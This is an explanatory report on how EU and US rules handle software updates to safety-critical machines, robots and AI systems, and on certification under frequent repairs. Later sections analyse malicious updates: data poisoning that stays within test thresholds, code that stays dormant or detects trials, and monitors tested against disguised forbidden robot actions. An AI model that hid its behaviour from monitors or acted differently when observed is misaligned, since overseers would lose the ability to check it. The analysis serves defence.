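A change requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also make further protection necessary, such as new guards that require alterations to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

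An integrator who lowers v_h might well meet this definition, because the robot would then need a fence with a switch that stops the arm. But someone first has to recognise that the risk has increased. The definition excludes changes the manufacturer planned, so it offers little protection against a manufacturer's update that weakens safety. The manufacturer would have to answer for such an update under its general duty to keep the product safe.

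The terms "adequately" and "protected" are vague. The European standards body CENELEC has been developing EN 50742, still a draft in 2025, to give makers a concrete way to meet the requirements for protection against corruption. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

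### AI systems in the EU: changes planned in advance

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses and safety components of certain products. A change after sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

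Suppose an AI system closes a valve when it recognises a dangerous pattern of pressure in a gas network. The Act lists safety components for gas supply among its high-risk uses. The provider plans to retrain the system monthly on new measurements, so it describes the retraining in the technical documentation, along with the tests each new version must pass. Retraining within this plan is not a substantial modification. If the provider later raises the pressure at which the valve closes from 5 to 6 bar, and the plan doesn't mention this change, the provider must examine whether it affects compliance.

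The Act mentions such predetermined changes specifically for systems that continue to learn after sale. Its general definition also excludes other changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. The plan matters as much as the system, because a plan that allowed "adjustments to the closing pressure" without a limit would let the provider weaken the protection repeatedly without a new assessment.

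For the gas system, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It judges whether the change is substantial and, if so, repeats the assessment. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years and the automatic logs for at least six months. Another company that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes over these duties.

The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, including by tampering with training data. This requirement addresses intruders better than it addresses employees who are authorised to release a new model.

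These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as the gas system, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. A system already on the market before its date generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, which gives its provider a reason to describe changes as small.

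These rules would not cover many of the assistants discussed earlier. An assistant that sends email and makes payments for its owner is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so its provider could raise the daily cap a hundredfold without a new assessment.

### Connected products in the EU: a duty to update

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires makers to repair their software, whereas the other rules govern when they may change it. It covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device, but exempts cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents started on 11 September 2026.

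A manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and distribute the repairs securely, normally free of charge. This duty lasts at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Consumer products should generally install security updates automatically unless the owner opts out. The Act's introductory text makes allowance for factories, where an automatic update could disrupt work.

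Manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A plant can then install a fix to the robot arm's network software without also accepting new stopping distances. Separate updates are also easier to compare and approve.

The duty to act without delay could conflict with the two-week wait suggested earlier, which also applies to new firmware that lacks separate evidence of its safety. The maker can prepare that evidence before release, or restrict the arm to half speed while the repair is pending. The conflict does not justify letting an update skip the wait just because it is labeled a "security update".

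Under the Act, however, a repair that only reduces cyber security risks and leaves the intended purpose unchanged is not normally a substantial modification. The manufacturer has to judge whether an update fits this description. A change that shortens the arm's protective distance might not affect its cyber security, so it could fall outside the Act's definition of a substantial modification and come only under the Machinery Regulation.

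### Medical devices in the United States: approving a range of changes

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI that improves with new data, this could mean a new application for each retrained version. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. The maker submits the plan with the device, and later changes that follow it need no new application.

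The FDA completed its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** which specific changes the maker intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and what results the new version has to achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the maker will control the risks.

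Suppose a program marks suspected bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining for images from new scanner models, if each version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a separate set of test scans and does not raise too many false alarms. If a version finds only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan. The plan also doesn't cover training the program to recognise tumours, because that would change its purpose.

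The FDA asks for changes to be assessed together to find harmful combinations, like the small changes, each within its permitted range, that together moved the robot arm's stopping line. An outside reviewer sees the limits before the first change, an advantage over the gas system in the EU, whose provider writes and assesses its own plan. But the reviewer examines the plan, not every later version of the software.

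The maker has to document the changes and tests in its quality system. For devices that can connect to the internet, US law also requires a list of the software components, a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, and updates to fix them.

### Where a malicious update would pass

| Rules | Who judges a change first | What triggers a new assessment | What has to be on record | Protection of the channel |
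|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | The carmaker, under an audited procedure | An effect on the vehicle's approval | Software before and after, purpose, target vehicles | Reasonable protection against manipulation |
| IEC 61508 | The organisation making the change | An effect on functional safety | Request, impact analysis, repeated tests | Security analysis if an attack is foreseeable |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Whoever changes the machine | An unplanned change that raises the risk and requires more protection | Interventions and safety software versions, for five years | Adequate protection against corruption |
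| EU AI Act | The provider | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Resistance to unauthorised third parties |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | An effect on cyber security compliance, or a new purpose | Software components and vulnerabilities | Secure distribution of updates |
| FDA change plans | The device maker, within an approved plan | A significant change outside the plan | Changes and test results | Cyber security rules for connected devices |

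All six rely on an honest initial judgement by the party making the change. They also require records, but that party usually writes them. None requires a second organisation to sign every update, a device that compares the old and new rules itself, or a public log.

A carmaker's employee who is authorised to sign updates could weaken a steering safety function and record that the update has no effect on the approval. The R79SWIN would stay the same, and an inspector who read it would find an authorised number. The employee could also enter the malicious file's hash in the register, so that it matched the installed file. Someone with a stolen key but no access to the register would be easier to catch, provided that somebody compared the installed file's hash with the register.

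Under IEC 61508, the same employee would have to write a false impact analysis and get it past whoever authorises the change. An independent assessor could discover the deception by repeating the tests, but not by checking only that the documents are complete. The log required by the Machinery Regulation would correctly record that the robot arm received a new version from the manufacturer. This would help investigators afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the arm from using the new settings.

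An attacker can tamper with a program and still stay within the limits approved in a plan for future changes. Suppose the test collection for the brain scanner contains 1,000 bleeds and the genuine program finds 960. An attacker alters the training data so that the program misses every bleed in patients with a certain rare implant. If the collection contains two such patients, the program now finds 958, or 95.8%, and still meets the 95% minimum. The monthly retraining of the gas system has the same weakness. A rule that the program may not do worse than before on any important group of patients would help, but only for groups that the testers have thought of.

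The Cyber Resilience Act's introductory text gives malicious code in a manufacturer's update channel as an example of a severe incident. A manufacturer that becomes aware of such an incident has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. Malicious code disguised as a security update is likely to be installed, because customers expect to install these updates quickly and some products do so automatically.

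## Can a certificate stay valid when updates are frequent?

Suppose researchers find a flaw in the robot arm's scanner that lets anyone on the plant's network alter its settings. The maker has a repair ready the next day, but an assessor needs six weeks to confirm that the arm still stops in time. If the plant waits, the arm matches its certificate but has a flaw that attackers know about. If the plant installs the repair at once, nobody independent has checked the code that now controls when the arm brakes. The legal tests in the previous section determine whether the repair needs a new assessment, but not which choice is safer. Switching the arm off for six weeks avoids both dangers, but few plants would accept the lost production.

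### Has AI increased the number of repairs?

AI systems now find security flaws that once took scarce experts to find, but it is much less clear how many more repairs have resulted. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview could, when told to, find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

Sistany also cites figures on flaws that attackers are known to exploit, taken from the security company Qualys and Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. Scanners found such flaws on computers 527.3 million times, up 78% from 295.8 million. Organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The figures cover office and server software far more than safety controllers, and they don't separate the effect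 of AI from other causes.

Repairs have also grown in at least one area. *X.js* (2026) studied flaws in software for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. It found that the median repair changed between 17 and 48 lines in each year up to 2022, 70 in 2025 and 235 in 2026. Repairs with documented help from AI were not longer than the others, but there were too few of them to rule out a link between AI help and length. If safety software followed the same pattern, assessors would have more code to examine for each repair.

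Sistany argues that most of the time spent on a repair goes into finding out what else the change affects, testing it, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to install it, and that writing the repair was never the main obstacle. He presents this as an argument rather than a measured result. Recertification adds another slow step. In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days, which is too short for a six-week assessment. The least dangerous flaws may wait until the next major upgrade.

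### The case against certifying a single moment

A security certificate can go out of date even if nobody touches the product. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, makes this case against the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which a manufacturer assesses a product before sale and again only after a substantial modification. He argues that the Act silently relies on four assumptions:

1. Finding a flaw takes scarce human skill.
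2. A manufacturer can know on the day of sale which exploitable flaws the product has.
3. Exploitation is a distinct event that somebody notices.
4. Repairs keep pace with the discovery of flaws.

AI agents that search for flaws weaken the first assumption, but the Act can accommodate this because it lets manufacturers deal with the most serious flaws first. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the other three fail outright. A camera with unchanged firmware may have no known exploitable flaw on Monday and several by Friday, because somebody has tested it with a new tool. Finding these flaws does not modify the camera, so it triggers no new assessment.

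Mayoral-Vilches's main evidence that the fourth assumption fails is a collection of 3,549 flaws with known exploits. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. He acknowledges that the data include only flaws that somebody exploited, fewer than 1% of all recent ones, and that most of the fall came before AI agents could develop exploits. A European database shows a similar trend, but 99.8% of the records he used from it also appear in the American catalogue. Whatever caused the change, the data show that a repair in a scheduled update often comes too late for the flaws attackers use.

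The argument applies less directly to safety. New attack tools can quickly invalidate the claim that a product has no known exploitable flaws, but they don't change how long a robot arm's brakes take to stop it. The certified stopping time still holds only while nobody alters the software.

Sistany finds a similar problem in Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT security. Evaluators may certify a product with known, unrepaired flaws if the class of attacker covered by the certificate lacks the time and expertise to exploit them. Cheap AI tools can make that judgement wrong by reducing the time and expertise an attack takes. Evaluators reconsider the judgement when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

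### Two robots with and without a defender

Mayoral-Vilches proposes replacing the one-time assessment with continuous defence. An AI agent under human supervision would keep attacking the product to find and repair new flaws, and the certificate would certify that this process is running.

He reports tests on two robots, the Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawn mower. An attacking AI agent tried to reach a set of objectives on each robot, first without additional protection and then with the Robot Immune System, which combines a firewall, stricter settings and logging with a defending AI agent. The share of objectives the attacker reached fell from 79% to 14% on the humanoid and from 75% to 8% on the mower. The defence also stopped the attacker from operating the humanoid remotely and from overriding the mower's safety functions and working-area boundary, all of which it could do without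 the defence.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that makes the Robot Immune System. His table of results doesn't give the number of runs or objectives, and he calls the defender's response times illustrative. The test also can't show how much the AI agent contributed, because the protected robots had the firewall and stricter settings as well. Some of the weaknesses needed only an ordinary repair, such as the encryption keys shared by every G1 and the mower's debugging service, which required no login.

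The defence also makes certification harder, because it replaces keys and closes services within seconds and nobody reassesses the robot afterwards. On a safety controller, such an agent would be another update authority, and anyone who took it over could weaken the safety layer. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that attackers could target the defender. It would be safer to let the agent search for flaws and apply restrictions that people have tested in advance, while still requiring the usual signatures for changes to the safety layer.

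### A small core that rarely changes

A maker can avoid many reassessments by keeping the certified safety layer small and separate from the software that changes often. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, suggests a way to measure this separation. Engineers list the hazards they consider intolerable and count how many have a barrier that works without the AI model, such as a mechanical limit or a safety-rated stop. If eight of ten hazards have such a barrier, a new version of the model can invalidate the safety evidence for only the other two.

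The barrier itself still needs a review if a change affects its sensors, its timing or the conditions it was designed for, as the slower scanner firmware does. A core that shares a processor with other software has a similar weakness, because an update to that software can use more computing time and delay the command to brake.

The core will also need repairs, since TRITON exploited a flaw in this kind of separate safety controller. A small core makes conflicts between repair and certification less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

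### ICAN-Deploy: the same identity for different software

A certificate could instead specify a hash of the safety-relevant parts and remain valid as long as that hash stays the same. The certificate's usefulness then depends on which parts the hash covers.

*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to canary releases, in which an operator first tries a new version on a small share of users or machines. The usual tools identify a system by the software it runs, so its identity changes during the trial. If a robot's certificate refers to that identity, the operator may need a new certificate for every trial.

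ICAN-Deploy computes the robot's identity from its standing instructions, two files of rules, its assigned persona, the version of the underlying software, and the names of its capabilities. It leaves out the capabilities' version numbers. A robot that can "grasp" and "place" therefore keeps its identity when "grasp" goes from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0. The update takes these steps:

1. The software checks the new version number and whether the capability still fits its declared interface.
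2. It runs the new version in shadow mode.
3. It enters the version in a provisional list, and the robot uses it for a trial, which lasted 30 seconds in the tests.
4. During the trial it counts signs of trouble, such as attempted unsafe actions.
5. If the counts stay within set limits, it moves the version to the permanent list in a single step. If they don't, or if something crashes, it deletes the provisional entry and the robot keeps the old version.

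Each robot runs this procedure by itself. To release a version to part of a fleet, an operator needs a separate tool to select which robots get it first.

The identity provably stays fixed because none of the steps writes to any item in the hash. A program that searched all 38 reachable states of a small model confirmed this. The team then ran 100 updates on one simulated robot arm and found the same hash throughout. When they added the version numbers to the hash, every update produced three different identities. They also caused a crash in each of 50 trials, and the old version returned every time. They did not test a physical robot or a fleet.

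These results confirm that a hash computed without version numbers doesn't change when the version numbers do. The paper raises the objection that "three independent corroborations of a tautology are still a tautology", and replies that the comparison run shows how easily a design can lose this property. That is a fair answer about the software, but it doesn't show that the updated robot is as safe as the certified one.

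Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a new version of "grasp" could grip much harder under the same identity. In the robot arm, lowering v_h, the assumed walking speed, to 0.4 m/s would change the identity only if the maker stores v_h in one of the two rule files. If v_h is inside a capability, the identity stays the same and the certificate appears valid. Although the identity is a cryptographic hash, it offers no more assurance about the capabilities than a label such as the software number that inspectors read from a car.

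The trial adds little protection, because the software adopts the new version even if nobody uses it during the trial. An emergency retreat that a robot needs once a month would almost always pass a 30-second trial without running once.

The paper supports its approach with the example of a million vehicles that each receive an update every week, which would mean a million changes of identity a week. But if they all receive the same version, an assessor has to examine only one, and a computer can do the remaining record-keeping. A safer design would use two hashes. The certificate would name the first, which would cover the safety layer's code, rules, settings and firmware. The second would cover everything on the robot and could change every week.

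### An identity for robots that keep learning

A robot that learns from experience changes even between updates. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors also worked on ICAN-Deploy, therefore separates the robot's identity from its software. The identity is computed from a written commitment that sets out the robot's purpose, what it must never do, its authority and capabilities, which bodies it may control, and who may update it. The robot may learn anything that fits this commitment, and a signed log records each change. Any change that would widen the commitment needs the operator's signature and produces a new identity.

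This resembles the stricter approval suggested earlier for updates that weaken safety. It also addresses the main gap in ICAN-Deploy, because a monitor checks what each action does instead of relying on a capability's name. For example, if the commitment limits grip force, the monitor should block a version of "grasp" that exceeds the limit.

The team tested four monitors on 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. A monitor that checked only the action's name let 24 through. One that searched for forbidden text let 16 through, and one that checked file paths in advance let 8 through. A monitor that traced what each action touched while it ran blocked all 32. But the test used only software, with no robot, and the 32 attempts included a type of attack that had already defeated the simpler monitors before the team built the fourth. The team states that no program can determine the effects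 of every possible action in advance, so the guarantee requires a restricted set of actions.

Another of their experiments suggests that answers to test questions are a poor basis for certifying a learning robot. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 questions on a test, so the test would not have revealed whether a supplier had replaced one model with the other.

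The proposal leaves two problems for a safety layer. The operator alone can widen the commitment and has a financial reason to do so. A robot can also become more dangerous without being given new authority, for instance by learning a careless way to carry a knife. Qin and colleagues also worry that people who have to sign too often will stop reading what they sign, so they suggest a simpler signature for routine changes within limits approved in advance.

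### Approving repairs before anyone knows what they are

The American plans for medical AI described in the previous section already allow ranges of change to be approved in advance. Security repairs fit this approach less easily than planned retraining, because nobody knows beforehand which flaw will turn up. A plan that covers them therefore has to limit the results of a change instead of its content.

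For the robot arm, an assessor could approve in advance any repair to the scanner's network software that leaves the settings file unchanged, keeps the reaction time at or below 0.1 s, and lets the scanner detect people at least as well as before in a fixed series of tests. A plant could then install a repair on the day it passes. The scanner firmware that takes 0.1 s longer would fail and go to the assessor.

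Such a plan works for repairs made in good faith whose side effects engineers can measure. It would not stop a back door that doesn't change detection or reaction time. People in a hurry may also relax the limits, much as Sistany warns that developers under deadline pressure can weaken a formal specification until the software satisfies it. He recommends reviewing changes to the specification as strictly as changes to the code. Changes to the limits in an approved plan should be reviewed just as strictly.

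### Evidence from machines in use

A safety certificate can also become inaccurate without any updates, because machines wear. Yang and colleagues calculate a protective distance of 1.90 m for a robot with good brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 s. If the reaction time rises by 60 ms, the brakes weaken from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², and the position error grows by 10 cm, the robot needs 2.86 m. An inspector who still relied on the original figure would wrongly consider the robot safe at a measured distance of 2.0 m from a person.

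They recommend that operators keep measuring how far a machine is from each limit, not just whether it passes. In their example, a robot may take an unsafe action in at most 1% of episodes. At release it did so in 4 of 1,500, so with 95% confidence the true rate was below 0.61%. Later it did so in 10 of 2,000, which raised that upper bound to 0.85%. The robot still passes, but by a much smaller margin, so engineers should investigate whether the change is real.

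Field data can also make a robot look safer than it is. Suppose a robot completes 500 episodes without an accident, but people intervened in 12 of them. Nobody knows how those 12 would have ended, so the share of dangerous episodes could be anything from zero to 2.4%. If the operator doesn't report the interventions, the share will appear to be zero.

A certificate that depends on field data therefore needs records that the maker and the operator can't edit. Sistany points out that CISA can count repair deadlines from the moment an agency finds a flaw because the agencies' systems report their flaws automatically. He knows of no similar reporting system between software makers and any authority.

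### Staged release and the slow camera

A staged release limits the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical firmware update to the camera of a mobile robot with an arm. After the update, the robot still completes 96% of its tasks, but its 99th-percentile delay (the time within which 99% of control cycles finish) rises from 72 to 128 ms, above the 100 ms limit. At ten cycles a second, about one cycle every ten seconds would take 128 ms or longer.

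The average success rate doesn't show this because a late reaction rarely spoils a task. The delay matters when somebody steps in front of the robot. At the walking and arm speeds in this report's robot arm examples, a person and the arm get about 15 cm closer together during the extra 56 ms.

The survey recommends four steps for every update:

1. Run the new version in shadow mode, without letting it move the robot.
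2. Release it to a few robots, or for a limited range of tasks.
3. Compare it with the old version in every type of situation, looking at success, unsafe actions, delays, human interventions and energy use.
4. Release it to all robots or restore the old version, according to limits set beforehand.

The first step is harder for firmware than for an AI model because a camera can usually run only one version at a time, so the maker needs a second camera or a test robot. In the example, the operator should stop the release, restrict the robot's movements, save the records, and restore the last tested combination of firmware, model and calibration.

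If the new firmware fixes a security hole, restoring the old version reopens it, but slowing the robot can make restoring it unnecessary. Suppose the robot arm had this camera and its reaction time rose by 56 ms. At its full speed of 1.0 m/s, its protective distance would have to grow from 1.2 to 1.35 m, but it could keep the 1.2 m distance by slowing to 0.87 m/s. A lower speed limit is a tightening update, so it could take effect without a waiting period. Before relying on these figures, the maker would have to measure the longest possible delay, because the 99th percentile leaves out the slowest 1% of cycles.

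Staging also leaves most robots unrepaired for a while. If 1% of robots receive a repair in the first week, 10% in the second and the rest in the third, 89% remain vulnerable for at least two weeks after attackers can start studying the repair. Urgent repairs need shorter stages, and robots need restrictions until they are repaired.

### CrowdStrike: the file that skipped the stages

A staged release can catch faults only in the files that go through it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file, without staging it, for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The file required Falcon to examine a 21st input value, but Falcon supplied only 20. It read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already disabled 8.5 million computers. Airlines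 cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but the data files went to everyone at once so that Falcon could recognise new attacks quickly. An automatic check should have rejected the faulty file, but the check also had an error. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files too.

A trial on even a few dozen computers would probably have stopped the CrowdStrike file, because the file crashed computers almost immediately. A robot maker could make the same mistake by testing firmware for weeks but sending settings or lists of approved tools straight to every plant.

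### Why staging misses malice that waits

Staging finds mistakes because they usually show up whether or not the robots are being observed. Suppose a maker tries an update on 50 robots for 14 days, or 700 robot-days. A fault that appears on average once in 100 robot-days has a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once during the trial. Malicious code that does nothing until day 30 will pass this trial however many robots take part.

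The back door that attackers put in SolarWinds' software stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a two-week trial could have ended before it did anything. Malicious code can also be written to activate only in a particular place. If the target is a plant with one robot, and the maker randomly chooses 50 of 5,000 robots for the trial, there is a 1% chance that the plant's robot is included. Code that can detect a trial can also run harmlessly until the trial ends, much as Volkswagen's engine software kept emissions low on the test stand.

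A longer trial exposes dormant code only if the attacker set it to activate before the trial ends, and it delays legitimate repairs to the other robots. To find code that is still dormant, people have to examine the update itself by comparing the old and new rules, rebuilding the program from reviewed source code and reading the public log. A staged release gives them days to do this before the update reaches every machine.
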